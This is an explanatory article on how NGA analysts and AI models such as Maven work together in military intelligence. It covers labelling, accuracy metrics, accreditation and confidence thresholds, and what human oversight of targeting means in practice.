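# Human-machine teaming in intelligence analysis and the claim that AI models do not make the decisions

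## Intelligence analysis, AI models and the meanings of "autonomous"

In human-machine teaming for intelligence analysis, people and AI models each do part of a task and use each other's output. For instance, a model searches satellite images for vehicles, an analyst checks what it has marked, and the analyst's corrections later help train the model. Intelligence agencies work this way mostly because they collect far more data than their staff can review. In 2022 the chief technology officer of Maxar, a commercial satellite company, estimated that one analyst would need 85 years to review one day of the company's imagery. The figure comes from *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, an explainer by the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank. US military satellites and drones collect a good deal more than Maxar does.

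Officials who run such programmes usually say that the models do not make the decisions. Vice Admiral Frank Whitworth, who directed the US National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency (NGA) until November 2025, made this claim about Maven, the Pentagon's best-known AI programme. He called it "a decision-making aid" and "not a decision-maker" in late 2024 at *Transforming Terrain*, a public question-and-answer session at the Council on Foreign Relations. Whether he was right depends on which decision he meant and on what counts as a decision by a machine.

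### The analyst's judgement and the commander's decision

An intelligence analyst starts with material that somebody else collected, such as a satellite image, a drone video or an intercepted message. The analyst works out what it shows, weighs it against other sources, and states a judgement with a level of confidence. The judgement then goes to someone who can act on it, such as a commander or a minister. The NGA, with about 16,000 people, does this for the US military and government in geospatial intelligence (GEOINT), which is drawn from imagery and other data tied to places on Earth.

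Much of this work is meant to give warning rather than to support an attack. Whitworth told the Council on Foreign Relations audience that warning takes up most of his agency's effort. Analysts establish what equipment and behaviour are normal at a place, look for changes, and try to predict the next one. The night shift typically finished its products by 4 a.m. for readers at some of the highest levels of government. At 8:45 Whitworth questioned the team at a meeting that always began with the same graphic, which showed what the agency knew and did not know about a possible escalation to nuclear weapons.

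In targeting, the analyst produces a "positive identification", a statement of how confident the analyst is that an object is what it appears to be and, above all, that it is military and not civilian. This statement goes to the target engagement authority, the officer with the power to order an attack.

"This is a missile launcher" is a judgement, and "strike it" is a decision. The judgement is true or false, and a later photograph may show which. The decision depends on the judgement and on the commander's orders, the law of armed conflict, the civilians nearby and the available weapons, so a commander can accept the identification and still decline to strike. A commander who does strike is relying on the identification, often with little time or means to check it independently. An official who says the model did not decide and a critic who says it did can both be describing the same event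 accurately, because the official is talking about the order and the critic about the identification.

The two steps are harder to separate in practice. Between 1,000 and 1,500 NGA staff work inside military commands, where they deliver to the commander without asking headquarters for permission. Software has also brought the steps closer together. US forces use the Maven Smart System, built by the data-integration company Palantir, to combine data, view detections, and manage targets and plans. CSIS reports that a user can select an object that a model has detected, compare the available aircraft or other weapons by time, distance and fuel, order the strike and then watch the result. Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, said in March 2026 that this work used to take eight or nine systems, with people moving detections from one to the next by hand. People still take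 each step, and they may well be different people, but the software that shows the commander a launcher now also offers a ranked list of ways to destroy it.

### The models and the words for working with them

Computer vision is machine learning that recognises objects or activity in images and video. Whitworth compared it with the airport camera that checks a traveller's face, but explained that his agency, the NGA, has a harder problem. The traveller wants the camera to succeed, and the face fills about 80 percent of the picture. The NGA looks for things that someone may be trying to hide, and by Whitworth's deliberately rough figure they take up 0.00002 percent of the picture. In a billion-pixel image, that would be about 200 pixels, or a square about 14 pixels wide.

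A large language model is trained on large amounts of text and can summarise, answer questions and draft reports. In the Maven Smart System it also works on the output of the vision models. According to CSIS, Sean Batir, a former chief technology officer for Maven at the NGA, told the journalist Katrina Manson that language models can take in thousands of detections and find patterns in them over time. An analyst needs much longer to trace a wrong sentence in a summary of a thousand detections than to check a wrong box against the image. *Stop Saying "AI"* (Wood, Robbins and colleagues, 2026) makes the general argument that people should say which military system they mean, because a criticism of one type often does not carry over to another.

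Both kinds of model can be part of a decision-support system, which is software that supplies information or recommendations that a person may accept or reject. Such systems date from the 1970s and long ran on hand-written rules. Wood and colleagues place them in a scheme by the US Air Force colonel John Boyd, who divided action in combat into observing, orienting, deciding and acting. Decision-support systems mainly help with observing and orienting, but they can also help with deciding by generating and ranking courses of action. "Support" therefore covers tasks ranging from finding a truck in a photograph to ranking one plan of attack above the others.

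Human-machine teaming requires more than a machine that supports people, because each has to help the other. *Human-Machine Teaming Systems Engineering Guide* (McDermott, Dominguez and colleagues, 2018) collects requirements for teaming from the research literature, two of which bear on who decides. People must be able to stop, redirect or override the system, because they are accountable for what it does. The system should also display its sources, limits and uncertainty, so that people can tell when to rely on it. The guide is advice to designers, and an agency can call an arrangement a team without meeting either requirement. McDermott and colleagues remark that developers of operational systems rarely use the published guidance on teaming.

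The last pair of terms concerns approval. A system with a human in the loop cannot act until a person approves, while a system with a human on the loop acts unless a person intervenes. If the person does nothing, the second system goes ahead, as with a ship's gun that fires at incoming missiles unless an operator halts it.

Either term has to be tied to a specific task. A user of the Maven Smart System orders the strike, so a person is in the loop for strikes, but may not be for sorting images. In MeriTalk's *NGA Official Details AI Blueprint to Operationalize AI Across Agency*, Rear Admiral Michael Baker of the NGA said in June 2026 that an analyst who takes up an image has already run computer vision on it, and that the computer helps show which images to look at. Presumably nobody has to approve each image that the model ranks low, since that would defeat the purpose of the sorting.

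### Three senses of "autonomous"

People use "autonomous" for at least three different properties, and much of the argument about models in intelligence comes from sliding between them.

- Autonomous in action: the system acts in the single case without a person's approval.
- Autonomous in authority: the system holds the authority to decide, so that its output counts as the organisation's decision and no person has to adopt it.
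- Autonomous in effect: the system settles the outcome in practice, because the people who could depart from its output rarely do.

US policy on autonomous weapons uses "autonomous" in the sense of action. Whitworth seems to have used it the same way when he told the Council on Foreign Relations audience that autonomy was not "an American way of war" in offensive operations but probably was in defensive ones. The ship's gun is autonomous in this sense because it fires at a particular missile without anyone's approval, but authority stays with the captain, who switched it on and answers for the result.

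A model can be autonomous in effect without being autonomous in action or in authority. Suppose a vision model marks 400 objects as missile launchers in one shift, and 40 of the marks are wrong. The software sends nothing onward until an analyst confirms it, so the model is not autonomous in action. The agency's rules make the analyst responsible for every identification, so the model is not autonomous in authority. But the analyst is busy and the marks are usually right, so the analyst rejects only 2 of the 400, both of them real errors. The other 38 errors reach the commander as the analyst's own judgements. In those cases the model determined what the commander would believe, even though everyone followed the rules about human approval.

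A high acceptance rate does not prove this on its own. The analyst in the example accepted 99.5 percent of the marks, but a perfectly careful analyst would have accepted the same share if the model had made only 2 errors. The evidence needed is whether the analyst accepted or rejected the wrong marks, and somebody has to find out which marks were wrong to learn that. Autonomy in effect is also a matter of degree, and it depends on the people as much as on the software. The same model might have much less of it on a quieter shift.

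Time probably matters a lot. In MeriTalk's *NGA Expands Maven AI System in Year of AI, Whitworth Says*, Whitworth said Army leaders want units to use Maven to make a thousand "high-quality decisions" an hour, "choosing and dismissing targets". One person working alone would have 3.6 seconds for each. The Army's 18th Airborne Corps ran a targeting cell of roughly 20 people in its 2023 and 2024 exercises with the Maven Smart System. If all 20 did nothing but decide, each would have 72 seconds per target, though this calculation combines two separate figures and does not describe how any real unit works. Whether 72 seconds is enough depends on what the person has to check. CSIS holds that human validation in the Maven Smart System speeds up targeting without any loss of rigour, but its supporting figures cover speed and staffing, not how many wrong labels users catch.

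### Maven from 2017 to late 2026

Maven is the best documented case of this, though the name is confusing because it covers several things. Robert Work, then deputy secretary of defense, set up an "Algorithmic Warfare Cross-Functional Team" in a memo of 26 April 2017, and the effort became known as Project Maven. Its first task was to use computer vision to find objects of interest in drone video. In Iraq and Afghanistan, the military had more cameras in the air than trained analysts to watch the footage, and some of it was never watched. By December 2017, people had labelled 150,000 images by hand for the first training sets.

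Google was an early partner but withdrew in 2018 after its employees protested against the company's part in military AI. Palantir took its place soon afterwards and has remained the main industry partner.

The project began in the office of the under secretary of defense for intelligence and security. In 2022 the Biden administration divided it. The NGA would take over the geospatial work, including producing computer-vision models, while the Pentagon's Chief Digital and AI Office (CDAO) would pay for the licences of the Maven Smart System and manage its text-based functions. Demarest (2022), in *Pentagon's Project Maven transition stymied by Congress, official says*, reported that October that the handover had stalled. The NGA says in *GEOINT Artificial Intelligence* that its responsibility began in January 2023. Its part, NGA Maven, consists of models that detect objects in imagery and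 video and feed those detections into other platforms, including the Maven Smart System, where people can view them. Even Whitworth sometimes conflated the two. When his interviewer asked whether Maven was the AI product applied to computer vision, he answered that it was a graphical user interface.

The same confusion explains why Maven appears to have become a "program of record" twice. The term means a formally approved acquisition programme with its own place in the Pentagon's budget. The NGA designated NGA Maven as one with effect from 7 November 2023, according to an announcement quoted in Defense Daily's *Project Maven Transitions to Program of Record*. On 9 March 2026 Deputy Secretary Steve Feinberg wrote to Pentagon leaders that the Maven Smart System would also become one, and he expected this to take effect by the end of the fiscal year in September. Newsmax's *Pentagon to Use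 Palantir AI as Core Military System* (2026), a Reuters report, gives the software's full name but mostly shortens it to "Maven", so readers can easily mistake the 2026 decision for a repeat of the earlier one.

Feinberg's letter also moved oversight from the NGA to the CDAO within 30 days and gave future contracting with Palantir to the Army. CSIS interprets the transfer as applying to the Maven Smart System. Baker's remarks in June suggest that computer vision stayed part of the NGA's daily work, so the agency probably lost the platform and kept its models. It is less certain whether the designation took effect on time, because the September date was Feinberg's expectation and reports from the following autumn mostly cover who was getting access.

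A May 2024 contract worth up to $480 million over five years was meant to bring the Maven Smart System to thousands of users at five combatant commands, the headquarters that direct US operations in a region or field (Albon, 2024, *Palantir wins contract to expand access to Project Maven AI tools*). A year later the Pentagon raised the ceiling to $1.3 billion, and the system had more than 20,000 users. In September 2026 a Pentagon official said it had more than 100,000 (Harper, 2026, *More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System*). The number of users had therefore doubled about every seven months, close to Palantir's claim of every six. The count probably reflects access more than use. The Marine Corps opened the system to all its commands on 1 October, and *US Marine Corps makes Maven available service-wide* (Terrill, 2026) reports that about 5,500 Marines had used it in the month before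 an August training summit.

The supply of language models was less settled. Anthropic's Claude had powered those functions in the Maven Smart System. In 2026 Anthropic refused to drop contract terms restricting Claude's use for mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous lethal weapons. The Pentagon then labelled the company a supply chain risk, and President Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using Claude within six months. OpenAI, Google and SpaceX have since agreed to provide models on classified networks, but when CSIS wrote its account, it was unclear which of them, if any, would supply models for the Maven Smart System.

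On 13 November 2026 the Pentagon renamed the CDAO the Super Intelligence Office, Newsroom America reported. The Coast Guard was seeking the Maven Smart System later that month, and Poland has agreed to pay about $300 million over five years to put it in every branch of its armed forces, according to TechRadar's *Palantir signs another major government defense deal*. The Pentagon now also uses Maven for logistics, readiness and budgeting, as Edwards noted in *Cameron Stanley* (2026). Maven has more than 100,000 users and the whole NGA has only about 16,000 people, so most of those who look at a detection on its screens cannot be NGA analysts, and many have probably never been trained in imagery analysis.

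## How analysts label data and refine the models

Maven users with no training in imagery analysis rely on what trained people put into the model through data labelling. Labelling means marking what an image or text contains, in a fixed format, so that a model can learn from it. To build a model that finds missile launchers, for example, people draw a box around every launcher in thousands of images and label each box "launcher".

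An agency decides which objects the model should find, has people label images of them, then trains and tests the model. It has people label more of the cases the model got wrong, trains the model again, and repeats the process until a version is good enough. An official then accredits that version and the agency releases it. This is ordinary practice in computer vision, and NGA officials have publicly described how their agency handles several of the steps.

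### Observations and labels

The observations NGA analysts record every day do not give the agency all the training material it could want, Whitworth told a Council on Foreign Relations audience. An analyst works through a stack of requirements, looks at the images for each, and describes what they show in "structured observations", a form of reporting with its own training and procedure. A label is different because it "translates directly to the model". Defense One's *NGA deepens push into AI with country's largest data-labeling effort* quotes a similar explanation he gave reporters in August 2024, that a person has to label the object in a very specific way for the model to use it.

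Suppose an analyst writes that two launchers are under netting at the north end of a base and were not there a week ago. A commander can use that sentence, but an engineer can't train a detector on it because it doesn't give the launchers' position in the image. The label would be two lines of data, each with the coordinates of a box and one name from a fixed list. It would leave out the comparison with last week, which probably mattered most to the analyst.

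Objects that the analyst doesn't mention cause more trouble, because training a detection model normally treats everything outside the boxes as background. The analyst had no reason to report the twelve fuel trucks parked beside the launchers. If an engineer turned the report into two boxes and used the image to train a model to detect launchers and fuel trucks, the training would push the model towards treating each of the twelve trucks as background. A labeller therefore has to mark every object on the list, including those the analyst had no reason to report, and this takes time that the analyst's requirement doesn't call for.

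Whitworth said it would be unfair to ask analysts to spend 15 percent of their time labelling data. He expected them to reply that their requirements concerned warning, and to ask which of those requirements they should drop. The NGA pays contractors to do the labelling instead.

### Rules and boxes

Labelling starts with a list of object classes, which experienced analysts are best placed to write, together with engineers who know how many examples a class needs. A separate class for each type of launcher makes the detections more useful but leaves fewer examples in each class. If 2,900 of 3,000 labelled launchers belong to one type, the other types share only 100 examples, and the model will probably be poor at detecting all of them. The model can identify only the classes on the list, so it either labels any other object as something it resembles or leaves it unmarked.

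The analysts also write rules for cases on which sensible people would disagree, such as whether to count a launcher half hidden by a shed, a decoy, or a shape only six pixels long. A class such as "military truck" is especially hard to label because the image may not show who uses the truck. A label can record only what the labeller could judge from the image and any other information available.

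Contracted labellers then draw the boxes. SpaceNews reported in May 2024 that in Maven's early days people had to annotate drone video frame by frame to teach the algorithms to follow vehicles across deserts. At 30 frames a second, one minute of video has 1,800 frames.

The boxes have to be accurate, which is hard when an object is only about 14 pixels wide. Engineers usually compare two boxes by dividing the area they share by the total area they cover, a measure called intersection over union. If two people draw 14-pixel squares around the same object, and one square is 3 pixels to the right of and 3 pixels below the other, the squares share 121 of the 271 pixels they cover, for a score of 0.45. Many tests require at least 0.5 for a match, so this pair would fail. The same offset on an object 100 pixels wide gives a score of 0.89.

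### When two labellers disagree

A second person checks the labels. The most informative way to do this is for both people to label the same images without seeing each other's answers. For example, two people might each sort 1,000 tiles, small squares cut from a large image, into "launcher" and "none".

| | Second person: launcher | Second person: none | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| First person: launcher | 80 | 30 | 110 |
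| First person: none | 30 | 860 | 890 |
| Total | 110 | 890 | 1,000 |

They agree on 940 tiles, or 94 percent. Most of that agreement is on empty ground, and much of it could have occurred by chance. Each person labels 11 percent of the tiles "launcher". If both assigned labels at random in those proportions, they would both say "launcher" on 1.2 percent of the tiles (0.11 × 0.11) and both say "none" on 79.2 percent (0.89 × 0.89), for a total agreement of about 80 percent.

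Cohen's kappa, which the psychologist Jacob Cohen published in 1960, corrects for this. It divides the agreement beyond chance by the most that anyone could achieve beyond chance:

kappa = (0.94 − 0.804) / (1 − 0.804) ≈ 0.69

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance. By a common rule of thumb, 0.69 is "substantial" agreement. Because launchers are rare, agreement on them is worth checking separately. At least one person saw a launcher on 140 tiles, and both people saw one on 80 of those, or 57 percent.

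Raw agreement becomes less informative as the object gets rarer. If the two people had agreed on 8 launchers instead of 80, and on 932 empty tiles, with the same 60 disputes, raw agreement would still be 94 percent, but kappa would drop to 0.18. A labelling contract that paid for 94 percent raw agreement would accept both batches.

An experienced analyst should settle the 60 disputed tiles, ideally using other intelligence about the location. Some disputes will come from carelessness and others from a gap in the labelling rules. If most of them concern half-hidden launchers, adding a sentence to the rules may prevent many more. Kappa doesn't detect cases where both labellers are wrong, because two people who are fooled by the same decoy count as agreeing. It is also less informative when software draws the boxes first and people only correct them, since both labellers then start from the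 same suggestion.

### The labelling contracts

Maven's collection of labelled images grew from an initial 150,000 in 2017 to at least 4 million by a later, undated count. The NGA says that NGA Maven has generated "millions of data labels". These figures give only a loose idea of the growth because some count images and others count labels, and one picture of a busy airfield may hold dozens of labels.

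The spending is better documented. NGA's *Contract Announcements* lists a one-year, $24 million contract, dated 29 July 2024, for Scale AI, a San Francisco company, to label data for NGA Maven. The agency called it a "bridge" contract, presumably because a much larger one was planned. On 30 September, the NGA (2024) announced that it had invited bids for the larger contract, named Sequoia. This was the agency's largest labelling effort to date, with a ceiling of $708 million over up to seven years.

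The Sequoia contract may run for seven years, over which it allows spending of at most about $101 million a year on average. That is roughly an eighth of the estimated $800 million that, according to Defense One, the whole world had spent on data labelling two years earlier. The NGA orders work under the contract as it needs it and may never spend up to the ceiling. If it did, the annual average would be about four times what the agency agreed to pay Scale AI.

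Enabled Intelligence, a company in Falls Church, Virginia, won the Sequoia contract. The NGA dates the award to 25 September 2025, but the company announced it on 24 November, according to Intelligence Community News' *Enabled Intelligence secures NGA SEQUOIA contract*. Payload's *Enabled Intelligence Bags $708M NGA Contract* reports that the news followed the government's return to work. Breaking Defense's *Startup Enabled Intelligence nabs NGA's $708 million AI training contract* describes the company as a venture-funded firm, founded in 2020, that specialises in labelling for classified systems. Its partners on Sequoia include BAE Systems and Vantor, formerly Maxar Intelligence.

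The NGA's invitation describes labels for the agency's algorithms, with NGA Maven as the leading example. Payload also wrote that the contract would let agencies use Enabled Intelligence's own computer-vision algorithms, but the NGA's account is the better guide to what it meant to buy. Sequoia also covers labels for language processing, analytic models and automating office work, so not all of its cost is for finding objects in images. The labelling may be changing. Edwards (2026), in *Enabled Intelligence, Seekr Expand AI Data Labeling for NGA*, reported a partnership in August between Enabled Intelligence and Seekr, an AI firm, to expand the work.

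### Training, testing and choosing what to label next

Engineers take over once the labels are ready. For each training image, the model produces boxes, names and scores. A program measures how far these are from the labels, changes the model's internal numbers slightly to reduce the difference, and repeats this many thousands of times. Engineers usually start with a model already trained on general images, because such a model needs fewer labelled launchers.

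They test the model on labelled images that they kept out of training. Recall is the share of target objects in the images that the model finds, and precision is the share of its alerts that are correct. If the images contain 200 launchers and the model raises 220 alerts, 170 of them correct, its recall is 85 percent and its precision is about 77 percent.

The result depends on how the engineers chose the test images. If they cut one photograph of a base into tiles and use half for training and half for testing, the same vehicles, light and terrain will appear in both sets and inflate the model's score. To prevent this, they have to keep all images of some places and dates out of training. The test labels also have to be reliable. Suppose the first labeller in the example above were a model, and the engineers scored it against the second labeller's marks. Its recall would be 80 out of 110,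 or 73 percent, even though it performed exactly as well as a trained person. The engineers couldn't tell from that number alone whether the model was weak or the labels were unreliable.

Public statements about NGA Maven give little information of this kind. In *VADM Whitworth Delivers Keynote at 2025 GEOINT Symposium*, Whitworth (2025) reported an 80 percent improvement in latency, the time a model takes to process images, over about a year. He told The Cipher Brief that this speed was the best measure of a year's progress. Speed matters when a launcher is about to drive away, but a faster model can be wrong just as often as a slower one. The NGA says on its website that NGA Maven has improved accuracy "to meet or exceed human detection, classification, and tracking performance", but it gives no figures and doesn't identify the objects or people in the comparison.

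After the test, engineers and analysts review the errors together. They may find that the model misses launchers in snow or mistakes a certain kind of crane for a launcher. The obvious remedy is to label more images of launchers in snow and of those cranes.

Active learning automates part of this choice by using the model's scores to select the images that people label next. Suppose an agency has 100,000 new tiles, can pay for labels on 2,000, and expects a launcher on one tile in a thousand. A random 2,000 would contain about two launchers. If the engineers took the 2,000 tiles with model scores closest to the middle, they might get a hundred launchers, along with many of the cranes and tankers that the model confuses with them. The hundred is an assumption, but engineers use the method to get a large gain over random choice. Whitworth speaks of millions of detections a day at the NGA, which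 is too many for people to label them all.

The method picks cases in which the model is unsure, so it can miss a new type of launcher that looks nothing like the old ones. The model may give the launcher a score near zero, and then nobody labels it. Engineers can add some randomly chosen tiles to each batch to catch such cases, but analysts then have to label a lot of empty ground. Engineers also need a separate test set, because a batch selected for difficulty doesn't represent ordinary images.

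They then retrain the model and run both the old and new tests, because retraining can make a model better at finding launchers in snow but worse at finding them in the desert. New satellites can cause the same problem by producing images with a different resolution or angle. The NGA expects geospatial data to as much as triple over five to ten years, so it will probably have to retrain its models often even if the adversary's equipment never changes.

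Some errors may be deliberate. Whitworth warned reporters in 2024 that clever adversaries would interfere with training data, according to GovCIO Media & Research's *NGA Goes Big on Data Labeling Amid AI Development*. He trusted analysts with 10 to 40 years of experience to spot this very quickly and have the model recalibrated. That seems reasonable if the model starts labeling buses as launchers. Analysts seem less likely to catch a few hundred false labels among millions that make the model fail only on one rare paint pattern, because they would have to come across that pattern and notice that the model had marked nothing. Recording who made each label and checking a random sample a second time would help more in that case.

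### How analysts' findings return to the models

The NGA would like its own analysts to supply more of the labels without extra work. The plan dates back to at least 2024, when Rob Shields, who managed the agency's ASPEN programme for modernising analysts' tools, told SpaceNews that one objective was for government analysts to label images as part of their normal work. The agency also says on its website that it aims to get better at converting structured observations into labels. Whitworth expressed the same aim at the Council on Foreign Relations but would not say when the agency might stop paying for labels.

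By June 2026 Rear Admiral Baker was calling the idea a "virtuous data cycle". According to MeriTalk, computer vision helps an analyst choose an image, and the analyst then works out what it means. The agency structures these observations and feeds them back into its AI systems, which should do better on the next image. Baker was presenting a plan that the NGA had not yet published, so it is unclear how much of the cycle was already running. A labelling contract that could last into the 2030s suggests that the agency didn't expect analysts to replace the contractors soon.

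A cycle like this can also hide the model's mistakes. Suppose the model ranks 1,000 images and analysts have time to open only the top 100. They find 20 launchers, but another 5 are in the 900 images that nobody opens. Anyone who judged the model by the analysts' reports would conclude that its ranking had missed nothing, although it had missed a fifth of the launchers. If the agency then trained the model on the unopened images as if they contained no launchers, it would teach the model to repeat those misses.

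One safeguard is to have analysts open some low-ranked images at random. A tenth of the 900 would contain half a launcher on average, so analysts would usually find none in one day's sample but about 50 over a hundred days. It also helps that analysts, according to Whitworth, usually watch the same places and notice at once when something is unusual, whatever the model has marked. He also said the agency makes most of its discoveries well after the satellite took the picture, when a hint from another source leads analysts to go back to old images. Those finds are especially valuable as training data because many will be objects that both the model and the analysts missed the first time.

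### Accreditation and release

Before a commander relies on a model, someone other than its developers should examine it. On 30 August 2024, Whitworth announced a pilot scheme for this at a press event, the Accreditation of GEOINT AI Models (AGAIM). DefenseScoop's *NGA launches new pilot program to standardize computer vision model accreditation* (2024) quotes him explaining that positive identification depends on good models and that a wrong identification might force the country to apologise. The scheme covers generative AI as well as computer vision.

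Whitworth set out four levels at the Council on Foreign Relations, and a model has to pass each before it can try the next:

1. Assessors look at the documentation, the certification of the people involved and the way they trained the model.
2. They examine the training data.
3. They compare the model's outputs with its inputs.
4. Whitworth didn't spell out the top level and thought the agency would probably not reach it for a while.

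He took the idea from the military's procedure for estimating collateral damage, in which planners move to a higher level of analysis only if a strike fails the simpler check. In AGAIM, a model moves up by passing, so its level shows how much scrutiny it has passed.

People who write or use the code are certified through a course called GEOINT Responsible AI Training. The NGA (2024) held trial classes that April and May and asks everyone who takes the certification to sign a pledge to develop or use AI responsibly. Whitworth said the course covers the principles of the law of armed conflict, including distinction and proportionality. The course may well make developers more careful, but a signed pledge doesn't show that a particular model works.

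Any claim that a model is accredited should therefore state the level. The NGA says accreditation evaluates how a programme develops and tests its models. A model could pass the first level with good paperwork before any assessor had compared its detections with the images. In May 2025 Whitworth announced that the agency had accredited its first two models, one used by NGA Maven and one from another intelligence agency, but he didn't give their levels. He also invited others to "seek AGAIM", which suggests that accreditation was voluntary.

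Two models in about nine months is slow for an agency that was producing many more of them. The NGA has since tried to speed up accreditation. SpaceWatch.Global's *GEOINT 2026* (2026) reports an accreditation campaign for computer-vision models that ran until 21 July. *NGA pushes AI adoption as demand grows for always-on intelligence* (2026), from the less established site ISS Tracker, describes a 90-day process that is open to companies and could give them an advantage in bidding for government contracts. It isn't clear whether 90 days was the time for assessing one model or the length of the campaign.

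Retraining can be much faster with GAMBLER, an NGA system that lets units in the field train a model for their own needs in hours or days instead of months. A retrained model is in effect a new model, so the old test results may no longer hold for it. The announcement of the pilot doesn't cover whether accreditation carries over to the next version. If accreditation does carry over, the label gradually loses its meaning. Otherwise, units will often be using models that nobody has assessed.

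Release also gives different users the same model. NGA models run in Maven, ASPEN and other machine-learning platforms. The agency aims to deliver computer-vision models to the military services "for use on autonomous systems". An assessor who found a model good enough for an analyst who checks each mark would have to reassess it for a drone, where there may be no analyst.

### How adapting a language model differs

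An agency can choose the classes for a detection model, buy the labels and keep the test images to itself. It has much less control over a large language model, because a company has already trained the model on an enormous amount of text before the agency receives it. In 2026, the NGA's deputy director, Brett Markham, said his agency "neither has the time nor the expertise" to build such frontier models from scratch, according to SpaceWatch.Global.

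The agency can adapt the finished model in several ways. The simplest is to supply relevant documents with each question, so that the unchanged model can draw on that morning's reports. Fine-tuning changes the model's internal numbers by training it on examples that pair a request, such as a set of observations from one site, with the report a good analyst wrote from them. Engineers can also have analysts choose the better of two drafts, then train the model to produce more text like the preferred one.

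Mark Munsell, then the NGA's director of data and digital innovation, told SpaceNews in 2024 that the agency planned to further train models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Microsoft on "NGA data and reporting". A year later Whitworth said this was starting. Old reports are useful for teaching a model how the agency writes and expresses confidence, but they are worse as a source of facts, since many of the units they describe will have moved. They also contain the agency's past mistakes, written as confidently as the rest.

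Summaries are also harder to check than boxes. An analyst can see whether a box fits the launcher, but two analysts can write different and equally good summaries of the same site. Suppose they compare pairs of drafts and agree on the better one 75 percent of the time. If each prefers the first draft half the time, they would agree 50 percent of the time by chance, so kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, is only 0.5. Their preferences may also reward readability over accuracy, because a busy analyst can easily pick the draft that reads better.

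The second level of AGAIM would be difficult for a language model to pass in full, because the NGA can show an assessor its own examples but needs the cooperation of the company that built the model to show what was in the original training data. The agency also depends on the company for the model itself. After President Trump's order against Claude, any agency that had fine-tuned the model stood to lose that work. It could keep the example reports and the analysts' ratings, but it would have to train another company's model on them and test it from the beginning.

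## What the model and the analyst each do, from new image to finished report

A detection model released by the NGA is one step in a longer process. People and software choose what to photograph before the model runs, and they decide what to do with its detections afterwards. Each step passes on only part of what it received, so if an early step leaves out a launcher, the people who check the later steps never see it.

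### Collection and detection

Somebody first has to choose where the satellites look. In *National Security Space Programs*, his testimony to a House subcommittee, Markham (2026) described a centre at NGA headquarters where agency staff and military partners together weigh requests for images against national priorities. Software is taking on more of this work. According to Whitworth, one system that the agency tested in exercises in 2024 cut the time to create a request from 60 minutes to five. The NGA also plans a software service that will continuously offer collection managers options based on the limits of the satellites, standing needs and current events, though the managers would still choose among them.

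Satellites can't photograph everything. Markham complained in May 2026 about people who want "to know everything about everything all the time", and ISS Tracker reported that officials consider continuous, real-time insight out of reach. If no satellite photographed a road that day, a launcher on it can't turn up at any later step. Missing that launcher doesn't lower the model's recall, because recall covers only the objects in the images.

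Software then cuts each image into tiles and runs the model on all of them. For every object it detects, the model returns a box, a class name and a score, usually between 0 and 1. Whitworth said in The Cipher Brief's *Leveraging AI in No-Fail Mission for U.S. Intelligence* that the objects fill about 0.02 percent of the view, a thousand times the share he gave the Council on Foreign Relations. Both figures could describe the same launcher if the larger is its share of a million-pixel tile and the smaller its share of a billion-pixel image, but he may have been speaking loosely.

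Whitworth told reporters in August 2024 that a trained model can do this while analysts are asleep (Defense Writers Group, 2024). But the model still needs computing power, and he said the agency was running far more detections on capacity stuck at its 2016 or 2017 level, which was slowing the results. Defense One's *AI is helping the Pentagon go from finding targets to predicting threats* reports that in 2025 he credited extra computing power, along with better models, for that year's improvement in latency.

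When a model gives a detection a score of 0.8, the chance that the object is a launcher may be higher or lower than 80 percent. To estimate it, engineers can take 100 past detections with scores near 0.8 and count how many were right. If only 40 were, the score is twice the actual chance. This can easily happen when launchers were much more common in the training images than in ordinary ones.

### What the confidence threshold leaves out

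The software shows the analyst only the detections that score above the confidence threshold. Suppose the day's images are divided into 100,000 tiles, 100 of which contain a launcher. At a low threshold, the model flags 90 percent of the launchers and raises a false alarm on 1 percent of the empty tiles. Raising the threshold reduces false alarms to 0.1 percent of the empty tiles, but the model then flags only 70 percent of the launchers. These numbers are invented, because NGA officials have mostly talked in public about speed and volume.

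| | Lower threshold | Higher threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Launchers flagged | 90 | 70 |
| Empty tiles flagged | 999 | about 100 |
| Total alerts | 1,089 | about 170 |
| Share of alerts that are right (precision) | 8% | 41% |
| Checking time at 30 seconds each | about 9 hours | under 1½ hours |
| Launchers never shown to anyone | 10 | 30 |

Because 99,900 of the tiles are empty, a false alarm rate of 1 percent means that false alarms outnumber launchers by 11 to 1. The model still saves a lot of work, since a person spending 30 seconds on each tile would need more than 800 hours to look at all 100,000.

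With the lower threshold, the analyst finds 20 more launchers but spends about 7 hours and 40 minutes more on checking, or 23 minutes for each extra launcher. Whether that is worthwhile depends on what the launchers could do and what else the analyst would do with the time. If an agency would spend 50 minutes of an analyst's time to find one more launcher, it should show the analyst any tile with more than a 1 percent chance of containing one, because the 30 seconds needed to check a tile is 1 percent of 50 minutes. If it would spend only 5 minutes, it would set the cut-off at 10 percent.

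Engineers, programme managers or the unit that sets up the software make this choice in advance. After a switch to the higher threshold, the analyst gets a shorter queue, finds that the share of correct alerts is five times as large, and finishes before lunch. But the analyst cannot see the most important effect, which is that the number of missed launchers has tripled. If the agency asked analysts which setting worked better, they might well choose the higher threshold.

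Letting analysts adjust the threshold would help a little. An analyst who switched to the lower setting would see the 20 extra launchers, but the last 10 would stay hidden, and nothing on the screen would show that they exist.

Precision also changes with the place, even if the model and threshold stay the same. In a region with 10 launchers in 100,000 tiles, the lower threshold gives about 1,009 alerts, of which 9 are right. At a vehicle park where one tile in ten has a launcher, 91 percent of the alerts would be right. An analyst who learned to trust the model at the vehicle park would be badly misled where launchers are rare.

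### The queue and the analyst's check

An analyst can't fit nine hours of checking into an eight-hour shift that also includes writing. Software usually ranks the alerts, for example by score or by the importance of the location. An analyst with four hours for checking can get through 480 of the 1,089 alerts, and the other 609 wait. The end of the shift therefore acts as another threshold, though probably nobody chose it as one.

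The NGA has this problem on a much larger scale, with millions of detections a day. Checking just one million of them at 30 seconds each would take more than 1,000 eight-hour shifts, so analysts almost certainly don't open every detection.

Many detections are presumably of things that have hardly changed since the last image, such as parked aircraft. Software can combine these into a count, so that an analyst sees that an airfield has 14 bombers instead of the usual 9. The analyst then works out why there are more and what the change means. The model in effect determines the count, because the analyst may look at only a few of the boxes it drew around the aircraft.

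Whitworth wants to take Maven further in this direction. He told Defense One that it could look for anomalies as well as particular objects, such as a truck in an unexpected place or a weapons facility that is suddenly very busy or very quiet. Someone then has to set another threshold, for how unusual a change must be before the software raises an alert. A consistent error does little harm when the task is to detect changes, because a model that misses the same three aircraft every day will still show five new ones. A slow build-up is harder to catch if the software compares each day only with the day before.

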